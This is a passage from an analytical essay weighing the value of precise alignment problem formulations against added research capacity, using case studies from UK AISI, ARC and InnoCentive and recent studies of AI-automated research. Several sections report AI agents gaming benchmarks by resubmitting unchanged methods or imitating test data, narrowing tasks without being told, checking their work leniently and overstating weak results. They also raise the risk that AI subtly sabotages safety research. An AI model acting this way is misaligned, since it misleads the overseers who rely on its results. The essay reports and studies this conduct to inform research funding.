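| 10% | 9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 1% | 9 | 0.09 | 1 |

If 30% of formulations are good, there are 60 good ones for 50 teams, so another adds nothing. If 20% are good, ten teams have to work on ordinary problems, and an attempt to write a good formulation adds more than another team would. As good formulations become rarer still, the average attempt loses value. At 1%, a good formulation is worth as much as nine extra teams, but an attempt to write one adds less than a tenth of what another team would.

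The rarest formulations may also be the best. If the 1% were worth 100 each instead of 10, an attempt would add 0.99 on average, almost as much as another team. This resembles the heavy-tailed case calculated earlier. Anyone who argues that formulations are worth attempting because good ones are rare therefore has to show that the value of a success rises at least as fast as its probability falls.

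The table also uses the average success rate, but a researcher needs to know their own. The employers who said that many people offered weak ideas were describing success rates well below those of the field's best people. Praise for a written proposal is weak evidence of a high rate, because early scores predicted later ones poorly in the study by Si and colleagues. A short trial is probably more informative, because many weaknesses of the ideas in that study appeared only after someone ran the experiments.

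Someone whose attempts succeed 10% of the time needs about seven attempts for an even chance of at least one success. At a 1% success rate, they need about 69. If each attempt takes a week, seven take just under two months and 69 take well over a year. In either case, the researcher still has to recognise which attempt was good.

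## Testing whether a precise problem brings in outside researchers

The objection to new formulations is based on the assumption that they do not change how many people work on alignment. The reply is that a precisely stated problem brings in outside researchers, who are established in other fields and have not worked on it before.

A newcomer is evidence for the reply only if they started work on the problem, would not have done so (or not so soon) without the problem statement, stayed in the field or at least long enough to solve the problem, and produced something useful. Counts of applicants and contest entries measure only how many people started. The hardest condition to check is whether they would have started anyway, because money, prestige, public attention to AI and personal contact usually arrive along with the statement.

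### A complexity theorist who asks for problems

Scott Aaronson looks like an ideal example of an outsider whom a precise problem could bring in. He had spent most of his career on quantum computing. He had known since about 2005 of the people who worried about AI risk, but kept his distance, wondering what they wanted him to do about it even if they were right. When readers of his blog later asked what would induce him to work on alignment, he replied that the main thing, ahead of money, would be "an actual potentially-answerable technical question" on which he had an unusual angle.

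Aaronson moved into AI safety before he had found a precise problem to work on. In *OpenAI!*, he announced in June 2022 that he would spend a year at OpenAI working on the theory of AI safety, and admitted that he still didn't know which projects he would choose. Jan Leike, a researcher there, had seen his reply to the blog's readers and written to ask whether he was serious. Conversations with Leike and others persuaded Aaronson that he was serious.

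He gave two reasons for having become more optimistic about alignment research. One was that people such as Paul Christiano, his former student, had laid the foundations for a mathematical theory. The other, which he gave more weight, was the arrival of systems such as GPT-3, which made the worry look prudent and let researchers test their intuitions. He also admitted that he had waited until he could defend the subject to critics. So by his own account, existing theory helped to attract him, but no single formulation brought him in.

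Aaronson listed three possible projects in 2022: learning in environments where one wrong query could be fatal, explaining a network's outputs, and letting weak agents check strong ones. His best-known contribution, which he proposed soon after he arrived, was instead a way to watermark text from a language model. A model normally picks each word at random according to its probabilities. The scheme replaces some of this randomness with numbers that look random but depend on a secret key, so someone with the key can later detect the pattern. The probabilities don't change, so the text is as good as before.

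OpenAI never used the scheme, though Google DeepMind uses a very similar one. The scheme is also easy to defeat, for example by asking for an essay in French and translating it. Some alignment researchers told Aaronson that they cared about stopping a superintelligence, not about catching students who cheat. Whatever the scheme's value, OpenAI recruited Aaronson before he wrote the formulation, the reverse of what the reply describes.

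Watermarking then attracted other theorists, including Sam Gunn, Miranda Christ, Or Zamir and Boaz Barak, whose insights Aaronson says went well beyond his own. This is better evidence that a formulation can draw people in. However, Gunn had been Aaronson's student and Barak was an old friend, and by then ChatGPT had made AI-written essays a problem for universities.

Aaronson now has a three-year grant from Coefficient Giving for a group at the University of Texas at Austin. In late 2025 he publicly asked the alignment community to send the group "any and all CS theory problems motivated by AI alignment", and offered to act as a sort of theory consultancy. He said that after a few years of work on alignment he still had no systematic answer to what theorists could do, only a collection of problems where theory had helped or might help. His group already had money and was recruiting, so its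 main constraint may well be a shortage of alignment problems formulated for CS theorists.

He can start quickly when someone brings him a precise problem. Eric Neyman of ARC wanted to know whether people who explain a trained network could replace the full record of its training with a short digest. Suppose a fast function f turns a long string x, the training record, into a much shorter string f(x), the trained model. Some properties of the model may be easy to compute from x but hard to compute from f(x) alone. Neyman's question is whether there is always a digest of x, not much longer than f(x), that makes those properties easy to compute and that someone with x can produce quickly.

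Aaronson soon had a possible counterexample, based on RSA encryption. Let N be the product of two large primes, p and q, and let f(x) be the remainder when b^x is divided by N, for some fixed b. Anyone who knows x can compute the remainder of c^x for other numbers c. A short digest of x, its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1), would be enough to do the same. With p = 3 and q = 5, for example, N is 15 and (p − 1)(q − 1) is 8, so the digest of x = 99 is 3, and 7^99 and 7^3 both leave a remainder of 13. But nobody knows how to find such a digest for a large N without first factoring N.

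Christiano's no-coincidence conjecture likewise led to Aaronson's paper with John Dunbar, an undergraduate. In both cases, a well-posed problem redirected a theorist who was already looking for one. This is a smaller effect than bringing people into the field, but it is still useful, and a funder could get more of it by matching problem writers with groups like this one.

### An agenda written for other disciplines

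UK AISI tried to attract outside researchers on a much larger scale. Its Alignment Project, launched in July 2025, published the research agenda that includes the twelve subproblems checked earlier. UK AISI grouped the agenda's questions by discipline and suggested that readers go straight to their own. It chose areas that it thought the AI safety community underrated. Its call for proposals, *The Alignment Project*, invited researchers "who may have never considered this topic before".

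UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in 13 applications. The fund had grown to £27 million by then, an average of about £450,000 per project.

Public descriptions of nine of the 60 projects give a rough idea of how many awardees were new to alignment. UK AISI's announcement covers three, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four in Canada, and Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* adds two. The last column in the table is a judgement based on the project leaders' fields and earlier work, and someone who knows them well might judge differently.

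| Project | Leaders | Main field | New to alignment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system built to be safe by design | LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit | AI safety | No |
| Economic theory of incentives and information, applied to AI | Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris | Economics | Probably |
| Training methods with more predictable results | Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli | Physics | Probably |
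| Simulated particle-physics data for testing how AI learns | Yonatan Kahn | Physics | Probably |
| Whether corrective training works on resistant behaviour | Linglong Kong | Statistics | Probably |
| Estimating very rare failures | Bei Jiang | Statistics | Probably |
| Safety guarantees from game theory | Zhijing Jin | AI | Probably not |
| A mathematical model of how training causes misalignment | Benjamin Van Roy | Machine learning | Unclear |
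| Data needed to learn people's honest preferences | John Duchi, with Van Roy and Ramesh Johari | Statistics | Unclear |

Five of the nine were probably new to alignment, or seven if the unclear cases count. If the same shares held across all 60, there would be about 33 or 47 newcomers. But even in a random sample, five out of nine would be compatible with about 13 to 52 newcomers, and this sample isn't random, because UK AISI picked its three examples to show the range of projects. The programme still probably funded at least a dozen projects by people who had not worked on alignment before, which is a lot for a field of perhaps 1,000 people.

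It is much less clear that the agenda's problem statements attracted them. UK AISI also welcomed projects on problems it had not listed, and most of the twelve subproblems in the earlier table were not well-posed. Several awardees also seem to be applying methods they already had. For example, Silverstein and a colleague had developed their training method before the award, and Jiang proposes to apply standard statistical tools for rare events to language models. The agenda may mainly have shown such people that their existing work was relevant.

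The money alone could explain much of the response. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the area, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year. The initial £15 million (about $20 million) was more than that. Awardees could also get computing power. The UK AISI advisers included Bengio and the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, whose involvement probably reassured academics that alignment was a respectable subject.

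It is too early to know who will stay. The Canadian projects have funding for one year and may get a second. UK AISI initially expected to reopen applications in summer 2026. According to a later notice on UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, but the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

Some of the team that ran the programme have since left to start a non-profit called Resolution. Geoffrey Irving, who was UK AISI's chief scientist, gives family reasons for leaving in *Reflections on AISI*, and nothing suggests the departures reflect a judgement on the programme. Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* mentions a small budget for outside research, so some awardees may get funding from it. But outside researchers who came for the grant now have less reason to expect another like it.

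### A prize for a single problem

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for proposals on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), its earlier problem of getting a model to report what it knows. *Prizes for ELK proposals* gave entrants a fairly clear test, which was to propose a training strategy that survived the known counterexamples. For every strategy ARC had thought of, it could describe a counterexample, a case in which the trained model would know the answer to a straightforward question and still answer it badly. This test is less precise than a conjecture, because people can disagree about whether a counterexample is fair, but an outsider could see what to try.

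The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals in about two months. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and gave another 24 proposals $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. That is about $1,400 per proposal received, which is very little for work on a hard research problem.

But many of the best entrants were not outside researchers. Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* names most of the people who shared the first $70,000. They include Jacob Hilton, who already worked at OpenAI and later joined ARC. Holden Karnofsky would have won $15,000 but was ineligible because he sat on ARC's board. Sam Marks won the largest early prize, $20,000. He was then a doctoral student in mathematics and later did alignment research at Anthropic. Marks is the kind of recruit we would expect if the reply is right, although he may have been going into alignment anyway.

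No one seems to have published a follow-up of all the entrants. If five of them became alignment researchers because of the contest, the prize money would come to about $55,000 per recruit, which is cheap compared with research grants. If the contest only gave people who were already interested something to do for a few weeks, it recruited nobody. ARC could find out fairly easily by asking the entrants what they had worked on before and what they did next.

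### Problems published before the money arrived

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a technical agenda in 2014, when there was much less money for alignment and most academics considered the subject eccentric. Its problems included how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent, and how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or refuted. If precise problems were enough to attract outside researchers, some sign of it should have appeared in the following years.

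Few outside researchers seem to have taken up MIRI's problems, though nobody appears to have counted. MIRI's own staff produced the best-known result on the second problem. In 2025, more than a decade after the agenda came out, the theoretical agendas in Arb Research's review had only 14 to 73 full-time equivalents between them. Aaronson had the right skills and had known about MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, for years, but in his 2022 announcement he credited Christiano's work and named no problem from MIRI's agenda.

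Christiano is a partial exception. As a graduate student in theoretical computer science, he worked with MIRI researchers on a problem about self-reference, and he later founded ARC. One recruit like him could justify many unsuccessful problem statements. But he had personal contact with the people who posed the problem, and was probably already interested in AI risk.

The low uptake is therefore weak evidence that a precise problem statement is not enough to bring in outside researchers. It could also mean that these problems were too hard, too far from what academics could publish, or not precise enough. Some were mathematical questions with a clear test for a solution, while others required researchers to find the right definitions first.

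### Broadcasting problems to strangers

Companies have more systematic data on what outsiders do with a precise problem. In *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009) studied 166 scientific problems that 26 firms posted on the website InnoCentive. The firms' own scientists had tried and failed to solve most of them. InnoCentive's staff helped the firms write a two- or three-page statement of each problem, with explicit criteria for a solution, a deadline and a prize. Anyone could enter, and the firms and solvers did not know one another's identities.

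| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Registered solvers | Up to 80,000 |
| People who opened at least one full statement | 14,659 |
| People who submitted a solution | 993 |
| People who won a prize | 59 |
| Problems solved | 49 of 166 |

A 30% solve rate is impressive for problems that the firms' own laboratories had failed to solve. Jeppesen and Lakhani surveyed the people who had submitted solutions and received 320 usable replies. Solvers rated how far the problem was from their own expertise on a seven-point scale, and each additional point raised the odds of winning by 3.3%. Women were less likely to enter, but those who did were 23.4% more likely to win. Jeppesen and Lakhani attribute this to the fresh perspective of people whom the scientific establishment has marginalized.

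The effect of distance is less certain than the solve rate. Its standard error is 1.7 percentage points, so the effect could be close to zero. It also lost statistical significance when Jeppesen and Lakhani left out people who had worked in teams. Only seven women in the sample won. Firms may also have favoured unfamiliar approaches because they had already tried the familiar ones. The same bias could apply in alignment, though, because its own specialists have failed to solve many of its problems.

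About 73% of winners adapted a solution that they or somebody else had already developed. Some of the Alignment Project's awardees are likewise applying existing methods. A precise problem statement seems to help mainly by letting people recognise that they already have a useful tool.

The study also allows a rough estimate of how much work one problem statement attracts. The average problem drew about ten submissions, and the people surveyed had spent an average of 43 hours on theirs, which makes about 420 hours per problem, or a quarter of one person's working year. In the earlier model with 200 formulations and 50 teams, a new formulation has to attract about 0.8 of a team for a year to be worth as much as another team. A typical InnoCentive problem attracts far less than that, even if a team is only one person. Posting a problem can still be a bargain for the firm that wants it solved,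 because outsiders do the work and the firm pays only for success, with a median prize of $25,000.

InnoCentive's solvers also had no reason to change fields, and nearly all of the winners won only once. Jeppesen and Lakhani show that outsiders can solve a well-stated problem, which is good evidence that stating a problem well is useful, but their study was not designed to test whether they stay in the new field.

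### What it costs to move an established scientist

Keeping outside researchers may be harder than getting them to try one problem. The US National Institutes of Health sometimes sets aside money for research on particular topics. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) compared these calls for applications with scientists' earlier work to estimate how topic similarity and the amount of money affected who applied. Both mattered, but the American Economic Association reports that similarity mattered much more.

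According to the abstract of an earlier version of the study, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), it takes four times as much funding, or an extra $1 million a year, to move a scientist's work by one standard deviation, which Myers calls a qualitatively small difference. The average Alignment Project grant is about £450,000 in total. If alignment resembles biomedicine, grants of that size would mainly attract people who already work close to the topic, as several of the awardees appear to.

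Biomedical laboratories are expensive, so theorists probably cost much less to move to a new topic. The published version of Myers's paper is also more encouraging, finding that the scientists who respond to targeted calls may be productive enough to more than repay the extra cost.

These findings suggest that a formulation could replace money. A statistician may find a question about estimating rare events closer to their own work than a vague worry about AI. Suppose that the funding needed rises fourfold for each standard deviation of distance, and therefore twofold for half of one. An extra $1 million a year on top of the usual grant then makes four times the usual grant, so the usual grant is about $333,000 a year. Moving a scientist by a full standard deviation costs $1.33 million a year, and moving them by half costs $667,000. A formulation that cut the distance from one standard deviation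 to half would therefore save about $667,000 a year per scientist.

This illustration is probably optimistic. Myers measured the distance between topics, and better wording might make a problem look closer without reducing the work of learning a new subject. A scientist who discovers this after six months may well go back to their old field.

### Separating the wording from everything else

None of these cases isolates the effect of the problem statement.

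| Case | Problem statement | Money | Attention and prestige | Personal contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson joins OpenAI | No specific problem | A post at OpenAI | GPT-3 and DALL-E 2 | Leike, Christiano and others |
| Alignment Project | Some precise, most not | £50,000 to £1 million per project | Governments and large AI companies as backers | Help from UK AISI researchers |
| ARC's prize | One problem with a fairly clear test | Mostly $5,000 to $20,000 per prize | Little outside the AI safety community | Some entrants knew the field already |
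| MIRI's agenda | Some precise, some not | Little | Most academics were sceptical | Mainly through MIRI's own circle |
| InnoCentive | Precise, with written criteria | $2,000 to $105,000 per problem | Little | Almost none |

InnoCentive comes closest to testing whether a precise problem brings in outside researchers, because its anonymity rules out most of the influence of personal contact and prestige. But every problem had both a careful statement and a prize, so the study cannot separate their effects. Problems with larger prizes received fewer submissions, presumably because firms offered more for harder problems, so comparing prizes that were not randomly assigned can be misleading.

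An experiment could separate the effect of stating a problem precisely from the effect of offering money. A funder could take 20 worries about AI and write each one twice, as an informal paragraph and as a well-posed problem. It would send the two versions at random to researchers in suitable fields, offer a prize to half the recipients of each version, and count how many started work and how many were still working on the problem two years later.

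The experiment would need many readers. About 7% of the people who opened a full statement on InnoCentive submitted something. If 5% of readers responded to the informal version and 10% to the precise one, the experiment would need about 435 readers of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were 1% and 2%, which seems more realistic for unsolicited email, it would need about 2,300 of each. Testing for retention would take even more, since only some of those who start will stay.

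UK AISI could get some evidence sooner from the applications it already has. All the headings in its agenda offered the same funding and prestige, but some had precise subproblems while others had vague ones or none. If the headings with precise subproblems drew more applications from outside researchers, relative to the size of each discipline, that would suggest that wording matters. The comparison would be confounded, though, because UK AISI wrote in most detail about the topics its staff and collaborators knew best, and they may have encouraged people they knew to apply.

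The 41 shortlisted applicants who did not get funding could help show the effect of money, because they read the agenda and wrote a full proposal, as the 60 funded applicants did. If many of them are working on alignment in 2028, the grants were less important than they look, but if almost none are, the problem statements did little without the money.

### What newcomers cost in supervision

Outside researchers also take up the time of people who know the field, and experienced supervisors are scarce. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* assigned each shortlisted applicant a research sponsor for four weeks to help complete the full application. If sponsors spent one day a week on each applicant, the 101 applicants would have taken 404 days, or nearly two years of one person's work. That would be about 12 days for each of the 33 newcomers who received awards.

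UK AISI also offered the funded projects an experienced alignment researcher to discuss ideas with. Spending two hours a week on each of 60 projects would take more than three researchers working full time. If each researcher can supervise three juniors, they could have supervised about ten juniors instead. Helping the funded projects may still be worthwhile, because a professor who needs two hours a week usually knows how to do research and mostly lacks context on alignment.

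Established researchers can also supervise junior ones. Aaronson supervised Dunbar's work on the no-coincidence conjecture and is recruiting doctoral students and postdocs, which creates junior positions that alignment organisations do not have to provide. A problem that attracts one professor may therefore be worth more to the field than one that attracts ten students.

Contests put more of the work on the judges. If the Alignment Research Center (ARC) spent two hours on each of the 197 proposals it received, that was about ten weeks of one person's time. Some of that time went to ideas ARC had already ruled out. For example, one commenter on ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* had submitted two rough sketches that ARC thought its existing counterexamples covered. A problem statement that lists failed attempts saves time for both entrants and judges.

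Inexperienced newcomers may find few positions. Resolution intends to grow to 40 to 80 full-time equivalents within two years, but does not currently plan to take people who need substantial mentorship. It acknowledges that hiring experienced researchers may leave fewer opportunities for less experienced people.

It is especially important that newcomers stay because supervising them takes time from other research. Suppose a newcomer produces 0.5 units of useful work in the first year and 1 in each later year, and supervision in the first year reduces other researchers' output by 0.3 units. Someone who leaves after one year has added a net 0.2 units, while someone who stays for five has added 4.2, as much as 21 people who each leave after one year.

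## Revising the judgement now that AI carries out research

AI systems now do a large share of the work of carrying out research, whereas the objection to new formulations assumes that people who can do this work are scarce. Anthropic has said that its model Claude writes more than 80% of the company's merged production code, according to MINT, a research group that publishes a digest of AI news. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released AI-generated solutions to 372 of the roughly 4,000 open mathematical problems it had tried. Each solution took about three hours of computing on average, as Aaronson recounts in the *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category* of his blog.

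In the earlier model with 200 formulations and 50 teams, another team was worth much more than another formulation. If AI let those 50 teams do the work of about 114, the two would be worth the same, and any further speed-up would make another formulation worth more. This assumes AI is equally useful on all 200 formulations, but in practice it is far more useful on some kinds of problem than on others.

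### Problems that a proof would settle

A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. For decades, computer scientists wanted to know whether an algorithm could always find one in time proportional to the network's size, without making random choices. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song showed that one could in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (November 2026). Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's 6.2 Astra. The three verified the result, then simplified and clarified it. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent roughly two years on the problem.

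Everyone already agreed on what the terms meant and what would count as a solution, so the AI needed little further guidance from people. A conjecture from 2009 shows more clearly what a formulation contributes. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis wanted to know whether quantum computers could answer yes-or-no questions about random data with vastly fewer looks at the data than ordinary computers need. They conjectured, roughly, that if a low-degree polynomial in many yes-or-no variables stays between 0 and 1 and varies appreciably, it must depend noticeably on at least one of those variables. They also proved that if the conjecture is true, quantum computers have no such advantage on most inputs.

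*Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that AI proved the conjecture in November 2026. This immediately answered the question about quantum computers, because Aaronson and Ambainis had shown 17 years earlier that a proof of the conjecture would settle it. An alignment researcher who proves that a mathematical statement would settle a safety worry makes the same kind of contribution, and it keeps its value when somebody else's AI proves the statement.

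The wait for a proof can now be very short. Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* describes two groups that heard the same question in quantum cryptography at a research institute in Berkeley and gave it to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student, checked and redirected the model every two hours, while Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai used a system that has AI models propose and criticise solutions. The two groups submitted their papers 3 hours and 18 minutes apart, about two weeks after Ragavan first had the idea. Ananth says that when someone mentions an open problem, researchers now first "see if GPT solves it".

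If either group had done nothing, the field would have had the result at most about three hours later. This greatly weakens the case for spending a year on somebody else's conjecture. A researcher should at least give the conjecture to a strong model first, and should expect that others have already done so. By contrast, work on a new well-posed problem can now begin without waiting for a team with a free year.

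These systems still fail often. OpenAI's system solved only about one in ten of the problems it tried. Whole communities had worked on many of those for years, though, so newly stated problems may be easier on average. ARC's no-coincidence conjecture remains open, perhaps because no proof exists. Alignment also has few well-posed problems. Only three of the twelve UK AISI entries checked earlier met that standard.

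### Problems with an agreed test

Some experimental problems in alignment have a measure of success that researchers broadly accept. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten known faults of language models, such as agreeing with a user's false belief or complying with a disguised harmful request. Three to five benchmarks measured each fault. Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about 30 minutes, saw the scores and proposed another. For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

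Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison favoured the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was the best of about 150 noisy measurements. But starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results, which suggests they did not need human ideas about methods.

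The agents were also cheap. Each cost about $4 an hour in model use, so running five for 48 hours cost about $960, plus the cost of GPUs. A human idea that took the full eight hours cost $1,200.

People still had to decide which faults mattered and how to measure them. These choices affected the results, because agents that optimised a single benchmark found methods that did not generalise. So a researcher who can write a good set of tests for a fault that has none will probably add more than one who proposes another way to reduce flattery. Agents already propose such methods for $4 an hour, and the tests would give them a new problem to work on.

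The tests also have to withstand deliberate gaming. Chen, Wen and Kirchner found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a higher score by chance, and others built training data to imitate the benchmark. The earlier advice to look for the least useful result that satisfies a problem's wording matters more when AI does the work, because an agent may try hundreds of methods and find a loophole that a person would have missed or declined to use.

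### Questions without an agreed test

Researchers usually start with a question that doesn't specify what evidence would answer it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on two such questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is receiving a different kind of data than it expects.

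An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 for model use, rented GPUs and full web access. Researchers who had spent months on the same questions for the original papers then graded the agent's papers on the conference's 1-to-6 scale. They gave the persona paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashing machines, although nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors. Their initial hypotheses were reasonable and resembled the authors' own, but the agents rejected them after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data. The persona agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their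 claims instead of redesigning the research. Both runs ended with more than half the budget for model use unspent.

The study has several limitations:

- It covers only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written the submissions. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question.
- A software fault reset one agent 14 times and the other five times, though the second agent's paper was not much better.
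- The agents had to produce a paper and could not simply report that they had failed, which may have encouraged them to present weak negative results as findings.
- Some members of the core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, and they acknowledge that this could have affected their interpretation.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's agent software. This agent used better data but spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and again made no new contribution. They could not test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. They planned to test stronger models but do not seem to have published any results by early December.

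*Into the Unknown* (October 2026), a larger study, reached a similar conclusion. It asked agents to write follow-ups to 15 papers from US national laboratories, in directions the original authors had proposed. The results were unreliable and incomplete. The agents checked their work too leniently, seldom abandoned a failing approach and reduced the scope of the task without being told to. Giving them more time did not reliably help. The study predates the minimum-spanning-tree paper by about a month, so the newest models may do better.

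Skilled execution is still scarce for questions like these, and much of the objection still applies. AI cannot yet work through the existing backlog of open-ended questions unaided, and a new one adds to it. Whoever poses the question could improve its chances of being answered by also specifying the data, the comparison and the result that would settle it.

It is unclear how much that would help, because the agents may have failed for lack of a precise problem or for lack of the judgement to carry out research even on a precise one. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the failures were due to poor creativity, poor judgement or premature commitment to one approach. A funder could test whether precision helps by giving some agents the original question and others a version that names the datasets and the standard of success. If the second group did much better, that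 would be a strong argument for paying people to make questions precise.

### Africa's forecasts for four kinds of work

David Africa, a researcher at UK AISI, had predicted much of this pattern in March 2026. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) divided alignment work into four kinds and argued that AI would automate them at different speeds. One kind is formalization, which means turning an informal worry into a well-posed problem without losing what made the worry matter.

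| Kind of work | Example | Forecast in March 2026 | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specified execution | Run a standard set of tests on a new model | Nearly complete automation of most tasks within 6–12 months | Roughly on course |
| Open-ended technical work | Design a new test for a particular tendency, or find a new proof strategy | On recent trends, people could delegate open-ended experiments by mid-2027, but not a full research cycle | Ahead of the forecast in mathematics, mixed in experiments |
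| Formalization | Define deceptive alignment precisely enough to test for it | Perhaps a twofold improvement, with no step change within 18 months | Little direct evidence |
| Strategic judgement | Decide which threats the field should work on | Probably the last to be automated | Little direct evidence |

Africa's clearest mistake was about theory. He tentatively expected the automation of well-scoped mathematical work to lag behind that of experimental machine learning by 6 to 12 months, so he thought human theorists would remain essential for longer. Within seven months, OpenAI had released its 372 results. His general account of which tasks are easy to automate fits this outcome better than his forecast does. It lists five properties, starting with whether people can easily verify the output. Proofs written in the language of a checking program such as Lean are among the easiest research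 outputs to verify.

He also claimed that formalization was the main bottleneck for most of his team's agendas, and reported that three of the five explicitly lacked the right crisp questions. In his view, a model can suggest 20 ways to formalize a worry, but a person still has to judge which one captures it. He concluded that funders should shift from paying mainly for implementation to supporting formalization and open-ended technical work. Technical employers had moved partway towards this view by late 2025, when most expected Connectors to become more valuable.

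The evidence for his claim is suggestive but limited. Five agendas at one institute are a small sample, and Africa knew of no good benchmark for formalization. The twelve subproblems checked earlier fit the claim, but they came from the same institute. The results of Kirgis and colleagues also fit it, but Africa helped set up that study and graded the persona paper. His 18-month forecast for formalization runs until September 2027, so it is too early to judge. He warned that a breakthrough in verification or reasoning could suddenly prove it wrong.

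### Whether formulations get cheaper too

As AI makes research easier to carry out, problem formulations become more valuable only if they do not become just as easy to produce. Models can already write them. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a coding agent that chose its own questions and produced five complete papers without research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers as borderline or better for a workshop but below the standard of a main conference, and gave them low marks for novelty and generality. Nobody had calibrated these reviewers against human decisions. The paper concludes that such agents most need to improve at formulating questions that matter. Changing the one or two sentences that described the research area also changed the kind of research the agent did, so even a little human direction had a large effect.

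In the study described earlier, which compared ideas before and after execution, reviewers' scores for a written idea did little to predict how it would turn out. If that is also true of formulations, producing more of them will mostly create more work for whoever has to choose. Suppose that a model writes 100 formulations, of which five are good, and an expert accepts 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. The expert then accepts four good formulations and 19 bad ones, so only about one in six of those accepted is good. With 1,000 candidates, the proportion is the same and the expert has ten times as much to read. If the expert accepted only 5% of the bad ones, nearly half of those accepted would be good.

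A researcher who only lists plausible problems is therefore competing with models that can do the same for very little money. Someone who can tell which of the 100 are good is in a much stronger position, as is someone who knows of a concern missing from the material the models draw on.

Faster execution also helps people formulate problems. Three theoretical computer scientists, Pravesh Kothari, Raghu Meka and Prasad Raghavendra, argued this in a guest post on Aaronson's blog in September 2026. They write that theorists used to introduce new definitions sparingly, partly because proving anything about one could take a decade and tens of papers. If AI can prove such things in hours, people can try many more definitions and keep the fruitful ones. They concede that the next generation of models may write good definitions too.

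In alignment, AI could help to find loopholes like the one that ruined the first version of ARC's conjecture. AI is now good at looking for trivial solutions to precise statements. An author can ask a model to solve a draft problem in the easiest way the wording allows, fix the statement and ask again. If this shortens the work from a year to two months, even someone whose formulations succeed fairly rarely could reasonably try several.

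It works much less well for a worry that nobody has yet made precise. A model can find a consideration that the author missed, and the author can check whether it matters. But if the model finds none, the author has no comparable way to check that nothing is missing.

### Whether checking becomes the scarce step

Even when AI produces both problems and solutions in large numbers, someone still has to check which are right. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* says the biggest question for policymakers and science funders is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas. If AI brought ten times as many entries to a contest like ARC's, one person would need about two years to judge them, instead of the ten weeks estimated earlier.

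*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that alignment is especially exposed to this problem because some of its tasks have no clear criteria for success and people's judgement about them is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding how much a set of honesty tests shows about a model far more capable than any yet tested. Training AI to satisfy human reviewers removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. AI also makes mistakes that reviewers may not think to look for. For instance, an agent testing a model might give a file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested.

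In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose such errors. Bowkis and colleagues worry that in alignment, an overconfident safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone notices the mistake. They argue that this could happen even if the AIs doing the research don't deliberately sabotage it.

Africa reports that Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, thinks people could check a case for a system's safety reasonably well using independent lines of evidence. This is reassuring only to the extent that the lines really are independent. Suppose five tests would each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time. If their failures are unrelated, all five will miss it one time in 100,000. But if a shared mistake makes all five fail together 5% of the time, they will miss it at least that often, and adding more tests with the same flaw would not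 bring the rate below 5%. Bowkis and colleagues expect such shared mistakes to be common when copies of one model do much of the research, though they have not measured how common. Using different models and methods could reduce the problem.

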